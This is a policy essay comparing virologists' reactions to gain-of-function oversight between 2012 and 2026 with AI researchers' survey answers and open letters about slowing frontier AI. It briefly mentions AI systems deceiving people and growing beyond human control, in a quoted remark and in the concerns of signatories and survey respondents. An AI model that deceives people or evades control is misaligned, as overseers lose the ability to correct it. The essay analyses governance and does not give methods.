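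Beliefs about danger hardly changed between the two episodes. Fouchier thought the experiments were safe in both 2012 and 2015, but he still joined the first pause. He and his colleagues paused in 2012 to allow time for a discussion they expected to win. In 2014, the Cambridge group made a harder request, asking researchers to stop until they had made their case to someone else.

The comparison can't separate the effect of who imposed the pause from the effect of who could end it, because both differed between 2012 and 2014. No government has tried a narrowly defined pause on this research with a fixed end date. The complaints Gryphon collected suggest that many virologists would have found such a pause easier to accept, though perhaps not those who, like the founders of Scientists for Science, objected to any limits on types of experiments.

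## How did virologists' views change after Covid-19?

Virologists' public positions changed less after 2020 than the rules did. In 2023 and 2024, large groups of virologists accepted that some experiments should not go ahead, defended the 2017 review system, and argued against widening it much. By 2026 the US government had replaced that system with a ban on funding. A virologist who had held the same views since 2017 could therefore have gone from supporting official policy to opposing it.

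Oversight returned to the political agenda because of a dispute over where the pandemic virus came from. Some people think it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the city where the outbreak began and where US money had helped pay for experiments on bat coronaviruses. Those viruses were only distant relatives of the one that causes Covid-19, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Others think the virus reached people from wild or farmed animals, and the question remains unsettled. *Virology under the Microscope* called both explanations plausible, but judged the evidence for animals stronger and found no compelling evidence of a laboratory accident. The virologists who wrote it thought much of the pressure for new rules came from an unproven accusation against their field, while people who suspected a leak thought the same rules were overdue.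 A laboratory accident could start a future pandemic whatever caused this one, so the case for oversight doesn't depend on who is right.

### What the 2023 commentary accepted and opposed

More than 150 virologists published the commentary in January 2023, as a new US Congress convened. They offered to help with any hearings on virology but feared that some people would use them to discredit the field.

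The virologists accepted a good deal of oversight. They wrote that there are "clearly experiments where the risks outweigh the benefits" and that mechanisms should exist to prevent them. They supported the biosafety committees at American research institutions, which include members of the local community. They also supported the special federal reviews for dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens, and journals' screening of risky work before publication.

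They opposed legislation. They thought Congress should oversee these decisions but leave them to scientists with the relevant expertise. They also warned that redundant or cumbersome rules would slow the response to the next outbreak.

Some virologists listed 22 useful experiments to show the value of gain-of-function research. The list includes work on viruses that attack tumours, drought-resistant plants and better batteries. Only two entries, the bird flu experiments of 2012 and a 2015 study of a bat coronavirus, are the kind of research that people wanted to restrict. The list is a good argument against treating all gain-of-function research as suspect, but it does little to show that the riskiest experiments are worth doing.

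About 120 members of the Australasian Virology Society wrote in a statement supporting the commentary that virology did not need "additional legislative controls" (Speck, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2023). They cited an Australian government review that had found the country's oversight comprehensive and robust. American funding rules would probably not have applied to most of their work, so fear for their own grants is unlikely to fully explain their views.

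Everyone on the two lists volunteered to sign, so the lists can't show what share of virologists agreed with the signatories. None of the joint statements from 2023 and 2024 reports a representative survey of the field.

### Agreement between opponents

In May 2023 the American Academy of Microbiology, a think tank within the American Society for Microbiology, held an online workshop for scientists who disagreed about the riskiest experiments. Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023), in *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, reported five findings:

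- Research on infectious agents is necessary for understanding, monitoring and treating disease.
- The risky part is a very small fraction of biology, though it raises legitimate concerns.
- Scientists should develop clear terms for it.
- Common standards for managing risk, training, mentoring and reporting would make laboratories safer.
- Scientists should engage more with policymakers and the public, and be more open about risks and rewards.

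One participant thought that everyone agreed on more than 90% of the issues. The remaining disagreements were about how to weigh risks that people can only estimate against benefits that they often cannot foresee. Casadevall and colleagues thought people's answers depended partly on their personal values.

These findings are general enough that both a supporter and an opponent of the 2014 pause could have signed them. They don't specify any experiment that should stop or who should have the power to stop it. Most of what the government had to decide was in the remaining 10%.

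### The NSABB's proposals and the virologists' reply

The NSABB had already begun to revise the 2017 rules. In October 2022, Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that the board's draft would also cover pathogens with low death rates. Covid-19 kills a small share of the people it infects, but it spread so easily that it caused a global disaster.

Lipsitch thought the draft made important advances but left "a lot of things unaddressed". One gap was research done without federal money. Boston University had said the rules did not cover a study it ran that year because the study had no federal funding, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

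The board finished its recommendations in 2023, and nearly 80 scientists, most of them virologists, objected in January 2024 in *Virology—the path forward* (Rasmussen, Gronvall and colleagues, 2024). They argued that the recommendations would bring much of ordinary virology under special review, including research on widely circulating viruses such as seasonal influenza and herpesviruses. Reviewers would probably find such work low-risk, but researchers would lose time waiting for the decision.

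The board also wanted to end the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine development. Rasmussen and colleagues doubted that anyone could have produced a Covid-19 vaccine within a year under such rules. To test a vaccine in small animals, scientists often have to adapt the virus to infect them, and a reviewer could regard this as enhancing the virus. Rasmussen and colleagues estimated that being unable to do this would have delayed essential testing by months or years.

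They objected most fundamentally to any rule that relies on what researchers can "reasonably anticipate". In 2001 a team added an immune-system gene to mousepox and was surprised to find that the virus could now evade the vaccine. Other scientists replied that the team could have predicted this. With H5N1, some researchers were confident that the virus could never spread among mammals, and they were wrong.

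Rasmussen and colleagues therefore wanted oversight to focus on results. Scientists would report any finding that suggested a heightened risk to people, and other experts would review it. Reporting would not bring blame or automatically halt follow-up work. This rule would be much easier to apply than one based on forecasts. But it would take effect only after someone had made the dangerous virus, which matters a lot in their own H5N1 example. Epstein answered the same objection in 2017 by saying that preventing an experiment always requires a forecast, and that still seems right.

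They also claimed that the recommendations had a chilling effect before anyone adopted them. They wrote that the NIH had rejected projects that had already passed the special federal review. There cannot have been many such projects, because few proposals ever reached the review panel. They also claimed that many scientists had stopped proposing work that might need this review, which is plausible but harder to check because there is no record of proposals that were never written.

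They wrote that many institutions abandoned research on the original SARS virus after the US government added it to the list of most tightly controlled pathogens in 2009, and that scientists therefore understood coronaviruses less well when Covid-19 arrived. They gave no figures, and research on SARS might have shrunk anyway, because the virus had stopped circulating years earlier.

### The review policy of May 2024

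In May 2024, the White House published new rules that required special review for more studies than before, but *Science* reported that they were narrower than the previous year's proposal. Attempts to recreate extinct pathogens would receive the closest scrutiny, and the rules gave more weight to the dangers research could pose to animals and crops.

Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways" than the old guidance, but was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about risky projects. Other supporters wrote in the *New York Times* that the rules were the clearest in the world for this kind of science. They wanted Congress to extend the rules to research with any source of funding, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

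Universities were more worried about the work involved. COGR, an association of research universities, wrote that the policy "vastly expands" the range of agents and types of experiment that need review, and puts substantial new burdens on researchers and administrators.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed an executive order on the same subject the day before. This left little chance to learn whether a wider review could work without driving researchers away.

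### The suspensions of 2025

The order told agencies to suspend federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted that several experts found the wording vague and so broad that it could stop studies with little risk and large potential benefits. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order.

In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) told institutions that the agency would carry this out by ending funding for some projects and suspending others. University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), a notice to the university's researchers, quoted the definition they had to apply, which covered work on a disease-causing agent "enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility".

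The NIH suspended 40 projects that year, more than twice as many as the 2014 pause had affected. Some of the suspensions puzzled scientists even more than those of the tuberculosis studies, because the projects did not use pathogens directly. 虎嗅网 describes these projects as studies of the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses. The NIH later suspended at least a few more projects.

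Researchers had complained about this kind of error since the 2014 pause. The suspensions are good evidence that officials had trouble identifying the riskiest experiments, though they don't show that banning those experiments is a bad idea.

### The ban of July 2026

The July 2026 policy replaced the 2024 rules and their predecessors. The U.S. Government said the change replaced lists of pathogens with an assessment of risk, so the new rules can apply to any microbe or toxin that can cause harm. The policy prohibits seven research outcomes, which rules out recreating the 1918 influenza virus, for example. A footnote extends the prohibition to creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. Purely computational research remains eligible unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of security concerns.

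The government also will not fund life-science research in "countries of concern", including China. For work in other countries, the funding agency must check that the foreign laboratory meets American safety standards.

Before applying for a grant, a scientist must state in writing whether the project could count as dangerous, and the institution must certify the answer. The institution's review committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise. The national board includes specialists in medicine, biosafety, law enforcement and ethics. Each year it can audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said their work was not dangerous.

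Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, presented the board as a way to stop funding agencies from evaluating their own work. It does so only partly, because the agency still makes the final decision. But the board must publish an annual report on its recommendations, which provides some of the openness that Lipsitch had found lacking in 2024.

A scientist whose project unexpectedly becomes dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. The scientist and the institution can lose their federal life-science funding for failing to report such a result, or even for failing to recognise it. Every grant must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which could expose violators to claims under the federal law against defrauding the government.

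On several points the policy is close to the opposite of what virologists had proposed two and a half years earlier.

| | Rasmussen and colleagues, January 2024 | U.S. Government, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What decides whether work needs extra review? | How dangerous the original pathogen is, with a new assessment if results raise the risk | Whether the work could produce one of seven outcomes and cause serious harm |
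| What happens after an unexpected dangerous result? | A report without blame and no automatic halt | An immediate halt, with penalties for missing the result |
| How are vaccines and surveillance treated? | Well-designed exemptions | No ban on "essential" medical products, but no general exemption from review |
| Who takes the lead? | Scientists and their institutions, with federal guidance | A national board and the funding agency, after screening by the institution |

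The text is also inconsistent about "potential" dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Such a project needs a plan to reduce its risks before it can receive funding, but according to the definitions section, the plan is not a way to allow "potential DGOF research". Officials presumably meant that scientists must change a project until it no longer risks a prohibited outcome, though a university lawyer could reasonably read the text more strictly.

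### Delays and further restrictions

The government gave itself 90 days from 20 July to set up the board and 120 days to issue guidance, which made the guidance due in mid-November, though another passage in the same policy allows 180 days. NIH wrote in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that it would lift the suspension and process the suspended projects once the guidance and the board were in place.

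This had apparently not happened by late November. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School still included the policy under future changes in *Immediate*, its running list of regulatory changes, and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. The list was otherwise up to date, with NIH notices from 13 and 16 November. Some of the projects had been on hold for more than a year, and as in 2014, the researchers could do nothing to shorten the wait.

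The NIH restricted work that had little to do with enhancing viruses. In October it revived a research network on emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said this conflicted with the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

A separate NIH proposal, *Request for Comment* (2026), was closer to what virologists had asked for. NIH suggested stronger local biosafety committees and less paperwork for low-risk research. But it also proposed extending its biosafety rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards, and Rasmussen and colleagues had called wider oversight of all microbe research a misdirection of resources.

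### Reactions in 2026

The American Society for Microbiology objected mainly to the breadth of the ban, warning that it covered categories of research the country needs to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, saw some good in the policy as a step toward holding other countries to American standards. But at home, he told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*), he wanted the government to invest in safe facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research". Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that infectious disease and biosafety experts had similar worries about preparedness.

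Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins who helped write the 2024 reply, was harsher. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes her as saying the policy was "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious diseases. She also accused the administration of treating scientists, rather than disease, as the enemy.

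Gronvall's claim about intent is hard to support from the policy, which includes a way to get research approved and faster reviews for emergencies. Her prediction about the policy's effect is more convincing, since scientists could lose years of funding for failing to recognise a dangerous result.

Lipsitch told Reardon that officials could make the policy anything "from too permissive to too restrictive". It could also be both at once. A scientist who reads "substantial risk" narrowly can declare a risky project safe, and the national board might never see it unless the funder disagreed or an audit selected it. Meanwhile, a university afraid of losing a lot of federal money might drop projects that pose almost no risk. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported that Lipsitch and Gronvall both worried about universities being too cautious in this way.

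### Did anyone change sides?

At least seven scientists who had been on opposite sides in 2014 signed the 2023 commentary. Casadevall and Imperiale had signed the Cambridge statement. Duprex, Whelan, García-Sastre, Pfeiffer and Schultz-Cherry were founders of Scientists for Science, which opposed limits on types of experiments.

Casadevall and Imperiale could sign without changing their minds. By 2023 the government had paid for a risk assessment and set up a review panel, so they already had much of what the Cambridge group had requested. The five founders of Scientists for Science seem to have changed their views more, since they now endorsed mechanisms to prevent some experiments altogether. They conceded fairly little, though, because the main such mechanism had existed for five years and had stopped almost nothing.

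Views on using the 1975 Asilomar conference as a model shifted in a similar way. The Cambridge group suggested it in 2014, and the founders of Scientists for Science rejected the idea. Ten years later three of those founders, Duprex, Pfeiffer and Racaniello, joined a call for an "Asilomar-like conference" on virology policy by signing the reply to the NSABB.

None of them explained the change there, but the circumstances suggest a reason. In 2014 a conference like Asilomar could have led to limits that virologists might otherwise avoid, but by 2024 new limits were likely anyway, and a conference would have let virologists help write them. Rasmussen and colleagues also liked how Asilomar had turned out, because researchers have since safely done many experiments that were inconceivable in 1975.

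Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, is the clearest example of someone whose views on specific restrictions changed while his aims may not have. In 2015 he wanted research on potential pandemic pathogens to end. In 2024 he praised a system that would review such research case by case, and in 2026 he had doubts about an outright ban. He had always objected to a small class of experiments that could start a pandemic, but the ban could also stop work on tuberculosis.

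## What do surveys show about AI researchers' support for slowing down?

Most of the evidence on virologists' opinions comes from people who signed statements or gave interviews, but AI researchers have also answered large surveys. The biggest, from 2023 and 2024, found them divided over how fast AI should advance, with no majority for slowing down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Some of that change may reflect a real shift in opinion, but some is probably due to differences in the questions.

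### Faster or slower?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025, reports a 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. They tried to contact everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses (15%).

Respondents chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that "would make you feel most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming any change would affect all projects equally. Of those who answered, 4.8% chose much slower progress, 29.9% somewhat slower, 26.9% the current speed, 22.8% somewhat faster and 15.6% much faster.

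A journalist could write very different headlines from these figures, all of them accurate:

| Possible headline | Answers behind it |
|---|---|
| More AI researchers want faster progress than slower | 38.4% against 34.7% |
| Most AI researchers don't want AI to speed up | 61.6% chose the current speed or slower |
| Most AI researchers don't want AI to slow down | 65.3% chose the current speed or faster |
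| AI researchers reject drastic change | 79.6% chose the current speed or one step either side |

In their preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) simply reported that respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. The most useful figure for a debate about restrictions is the 34.7% who wanted any slowdown. Only about one in seven of that group wanted progress to be much slower, the closest available answer to a pause. The survey took place seven months after the open letter that called for a pause.

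The survey question made slowing down look easier than it is because it assumed that every project would slow equally. Respondents did not have to consider the risk that others would keep going while they slowed down, yet only about a third preferred a slower pace. The question also did not specify who would impose the slowdown or who would end it, so someone could choose "somewhat slower" and still oppose every actual proposal for achieving it.

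The answers are also dated. "Current speed" meant the speed in late 2023, when respondents thought AI would need about 19 years to have an even chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper. In the July 2026 statement that akrolsmir published, employees of the frontier companies wrote that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If progress has sped up since 2023, a researcher who still prefers the 2023 speed would now have to favour a slowdown. This makes it hardest to infer what the 26.9% who chose the current speed would support today.

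### Concern is more common than support for a slowdown

The 2023 respondents were more worried than their answers on speed suggest. Grace and colleagues asked them to estimate how humanity would fare if machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Fifty-eight percent gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and 38% gave it at least 10%. Still, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

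Seventy percent of respondents thought society should give safety research more priority, up from 49% in a similar survey in 2016. About half as many wanted slower progress. More safety research doesn't require most AI researchers to give up any of their own work, which may explain part of the gap.

In a random part of the sample, 55% thought that concerns about future AI risks came "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstandings of AI research. A majority of respondents also gave extinction-level outcomes a chance of 5% or more, so some must have held both views. The influenza researchers of 2012 had similarly dismissed the public's fear that a virus would escape.

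Severin Field found the same mixture in a much smaller survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The survey also found that 42% thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most tasks, was too far away to be worth worrying about.

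The 77% also depends on who was in the sample. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 4.71 on whether their colleagues should be concerned, while academics and engineers both averaged below 4. A survey with a larger share of safety researchers will show more concern, even if nobody has changed their mind.

Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that safety work often slows progress. If someone supports safety work without expecting it to slow progress, their support doesn't show whether they would accept a slowdown.

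### What worries AI researchers most?

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) wrote *What are AI researchers worried about?* to correct a public debate that they thought a few powerful voices dominated. In June and July 2024, their team at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 researchers who had written AI preprints to take a survey, without offering a reward, and analysed 4,260 responses. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed responses from only 4.3% of those invited.

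Most of these researchers (87%) thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

The UCL team asked respondents whether they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). A researcher who was happy with the existing pace, or even wanted it slightly faster, could reasonably disagree with such an extreme statement. The result therefore probably doesn't show that researchers had become more cautious in the nine months since the 2023 survey, in which slightly more people had wanted to speed up than slow down.

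The team also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk made up 3.4%. Roughly 60 people (1.6%) worried most about the speed of development, and 1.0% worried most that progress would stall.

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title with "Our survey suggests not". This goes too far, because the survey asked for each person's greatest worry and so can't show how many had a lesser worry about extinction. Someone could consistently have told Grace's team that extinction was 10% likely and told the UCL team that they worried most about criminals using AI.

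The result also depends on how the team defined its categories. It counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. The five categories total 12.0%, more than malicious use. That total is an upper limit, because one answer could fall into as many as three categories and some respondents may have meant milder problems. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledged that it involved subjective judgment and that more people worried about controlling advanced AI than about existential risk. Even so, 12% is a small minority, and the results still support the team's broader conclusion that researchers worry about many different things.

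The belief that AGI is inevitable seems to weaken the link between worry and support for restraint. About half of the respondents (51%) held this belief, and the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) listed a sense of technological inevitability among its main findings. These respondents were more likely than other researchers to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%). The respondents who wanted speed and those who worried about these risks may be different people. But a researcher who expects AGI to arrive whatever anyone does has little reason to support a pause, however dangerous AGI might be.

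### Support for particular rules

Researchers were less divided over specific rules. Only a quarter of the UCL respondents thought AI companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. More than 65% wanted companies either to get creators' permission or to let them opt out. Requiring permission was nearly as popular among researchers in industry (43%) as among academics (47%).

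A strict permission rule would probably slow companies down, because they would have to license or discard a lot of data. So large numbers of AI researchers can support a binding restriction on their own field, at least when they see it as a matter of fairness to others. But the rule would restrict companies, and 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

In a survey of 475 people for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, 77% gave priority to AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly, according to O'Donovan and colleagues. This was a much easier choice, because hardly anyone favours an unacceptable balance and each respondent could decide what "acceptable" meant. The Decoder reported that two thirds of the participants were academics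 and just over half were in North America.

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 2,652 people they contacted, 524 (20%) took part. A strong majority thought that institutions doing machine-learning research should review it for possible harms before publishing it. Such review is the closest match in these surveys to oversight in virology.

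This is one of the few cases where the two professions can be compared on a similar proposal, and their views look alike. The virologists who published the 2023 commentary also supported review by scientists' own institutions and screening by journals before publication. Both groups accepted oversight that their colleagues would run after the experiment or training run. In doing so, neither agreed to let an outside body stop the work itself. The comparison is loose, because the virologists chose to sign a text while the AI researchers answered a questionnaire. Many AI researchers also had little experience of such reviews in 2019, so they judged the idea without having faced the delays that virologists complained about.

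### Who answered?

Because 85% of the invited researchers did not respond, the 2023 results could differ considerably from the views of everyone invited. Only 34.7% of respondents preferred slower progress, but if 53% of nonrespondents did, there would have been a majority for slowing down among everyone invited. That difference of 18 percentage points between the two groups would be large, but nobody can rule it out from the response rate alone.

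Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was among those who ignored the invitation. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Mitchell suggested that such surveys attract junior researchers, who get less email, and people keen to be heard. Mitchell also criticised the choice of venues, which left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

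Grace and colleagues had tried to prevent this kind of bias. They offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation, after payment substantially raised the response rate in a pilot. Their invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They also compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents, using public information about their careers.

Mitchell was partly right about seniority, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. But this probably made little difference to the results on risk, because junior and senior respondents gave similar estimates of how likely extremely bad outcomes were. Only about one respondent in ten had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people, which suggests that the sample wasn't made up mainly of activists.

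The shortage of people from industry is a bigger problem for the question of slowing down, because company staff would have to do most of the stopping. People from industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. In the UCL survey, researchers in firms were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) also found company and academic researchers divided in the 25 interviews they conducted for *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. A sample with more people from industry might therefore have given different answers on speed. Grace and colleagues tested whether career and background were associated with expectations about when advanced AI would arrive and how it would turn out, but not with preferred speed.

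The UCL team reached fewer of the people it invited and made fewer checks. It acknowledged that people interested in its questions were more likely to answer them. Its survey was also only in English.

### Were the questions fair?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought some of the questions were leading. O'Donovan and colleagues objected that the survey was run by an organisation focused on existential risk and treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They also argued that asking people to put a probability on human extinction hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are.

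Grace and colleagues agree that AI researchers are not expert forecasters, but think their familiarity with the technology still makes their guesses useful. To see how much the wording mattered, they put three versions of the extinction question to different people. The share who gave extinction or a similar catastrophe at least a 10% chance was fairly stable, ranging from 41% to 51%. Other answers depended more on the wording. When the team asked in how many years machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, the combined answer was 17 years. When it asked how likely this was by certain dates, the answers implied 34 years.

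This is good evidence for the critics' claim that the forecasts are fragile. It matters much less for the question about speed, because researchers answered it by stating a preference rather than making a forecast. Any bias in that question's wording favoured slowing down, since it removed the worry about competitors, yet most respondents did not choose a slower pace.

### The survey of November 2026

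The majority that Sandle reported is the first sign that opinion among AI researchers in general may have shifted since 2023. A shift is plausible because all the earlier surveys predate the events of 2026. But the size of any shift is unclear, because 34.7% and "more than half" come from different questions.

The new figure combines people who want to slow frontier development with people who want to stop it. In 2023 the milder option was six times as popular as the stronger one, so most of the new majority may also prefer the milder option. The new figure also concerns frontier AI development, whereas the 2023 question was about AI progress everywhere. Most academics do not build frontier models, so they can favour slowing that work without giving up anything themselves, much as an epidemiologist could sign the Cambridge statement in 2014 without closing a laboratory.

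Employees of the frontier companies are in a different position, because a slowdown would stop their own projects. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many signatories of the July 2026 statement and told Fortune (2026) that "they don’t want a pause".

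## What have AI researchers asked for in public statements?

AI researchers have signed four prominent public statements since 2023 about the dangers or the pace of their field. In March 2023, signers called for a pause; in May 2023, for attention to the risk of extinction; and in October 2025, for a ban on superintelligence. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies made a more modest request, for the means to slow AI down later if that becomes necessary.

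### The three earlier statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if AI companies did not act quickly. No company paused, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, founded the AI company xAI the same year.

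Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But the letter had called for companies and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules. That would not have required better models, and Amodei himself now wants such rules.

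In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety organised a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though none of them had signed the March letter. The Center wanted to show that experts agreed about the risk, and it did not propose a policy. That November, governments including those of the United States and China met in Britain and acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. They agreed to keep talking but set no limits, and it is hard to tell how much the statement influenced them.

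The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence attracted a much broader group of supporters, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right. A poll released with it found that about two thirds of American adults thought nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the Trump White House on AI, objected that the text did not explain how a ban would work. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that agreement in principle gives people a reason to work out the details. The frontier companies continued their work, and the US government did not adopt the ban.

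| Statement | Who would impose it? | Whose work would stop? | When would it apply? | Who would end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023: six-month pause | The companies, or governments if the companies were slow | All training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At once | Nobody named; at least six months |
| May 2023: extinction risk | No restriction proposed | Nobody's | Not applicable | Not applicable |
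| October 2025: superintelligence | Nobody named, though a prohibition implies governments | All development of superintelligence | At once | Nobody named; until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| July 2026: "Pacing the Frontier" | Nobody named; the US government would support work on the tools | Nobody's for now; later, perhaps automated AI development everywhere | Only if someone decides to use the tools | Nobody named |

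None of the proposed restrictions specified a person or body that could lift it. Influenza researchers cared a great deal about this in 2012 and 2014, but it mattered less to most people who signed the October 2025 call, because they did not build frontier models and had no work of their own to resume. The company heads, who would have had to stop work under the March 2023 letter, signed only the one-sentence statement, which did not restrict anyone.

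### "Pacing the Frontier"

The employees who signed the statement of 28 July 2026 asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing all frontier AI development. They thought nobody had these tools yet. They feared that AI could soon improve faster than people could understand or control it, and wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

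They did not describe the tools. Experts told Nolan that companies want a neutral, government-backed system that can verify that a slowdown is happening and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. Some experts compared this to nuclear arms control.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, thinks three drafting choices brought in more signatures. The statement calls for preparation rather than action, uses the word "pace" where earlier campaigners had said "pause" or "shut down", and does not spell out how bad the worst outcomes might be. People could therefore sign without agreeing on whether it was time to slow down, or on what would happen if nobody did (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

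The comments that some signatories added suggest he is right. The copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day includes 70 of them, and their writers disagree about almost everything except the request:

- Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned AI at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option in case it became so.
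- Danny Sawyer, a Google researcher, thought that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good. He signed because, if someone does try, a carefully planned attempt would be better than a sudden reaction to a crisis.
- Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance.
- Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do" while nobody knows how to control them.

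If a government proposed using the tools next month, Carroll might well support it, while Hadfield and Moore might not. The signatures are good evidence that many people inside the companies want to prepare, but a poor guide to how many would accept a slowdown.

AI researchers meant different things by "pace." Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down should mean moving more research and development into safety, not doing less of it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted to "coordinate to slow down the race" in the ordinary sense. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed but noted that the idea would need much more clarity.

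Ball is the best example of someone won over by the wording. He had criticised the superintelligence ban nine months earlier, but by July 2026 he worked at OpenAI and was proud to have signed the new statement. He did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for it. The new statement answered his earlier objection because it was a request for the missing details.

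Several people also wanted to let others know how many of their colleagues were worried. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, thought coordination would become possible once people in every company, and in both China and the United States, could see that all the others wanted to slow down too. This is a sensible response to an assurance problem, but the statement could help only a little. It showed that signatories wanted the option but not that they would use it, and nearly all of them worked for American companies.

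### Who signed?

The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, and 267 of them were anonymous.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share of the list | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate |
| All others | 18 | 2% | No estimate |

Almost half the signatories came from the smallest of the first three companies. The few from outside those three included people from Thinking Machines, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Mowshowitz found xAI, now part of SpaceX, conspicuously absent.

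The shares of staff are rough estimates that Andrew Trask posted on social media that evening. Trask searched the statement's web page for each company's name and divided the number of matches by the company's headcount on LinkedIn. The searches found slightly more matches than akrolsmir's count (546 for Anthropic, for example), but this hardly changes the percentages. The headcounts are a bigger problem because people list their own jobs on LinkedIn and their profiles can be out of date. For Google, Trask seems to have used only Google DeepMind's headcount, although the signatories included people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. DeepMind's true share is therefore probably below 1.9%.

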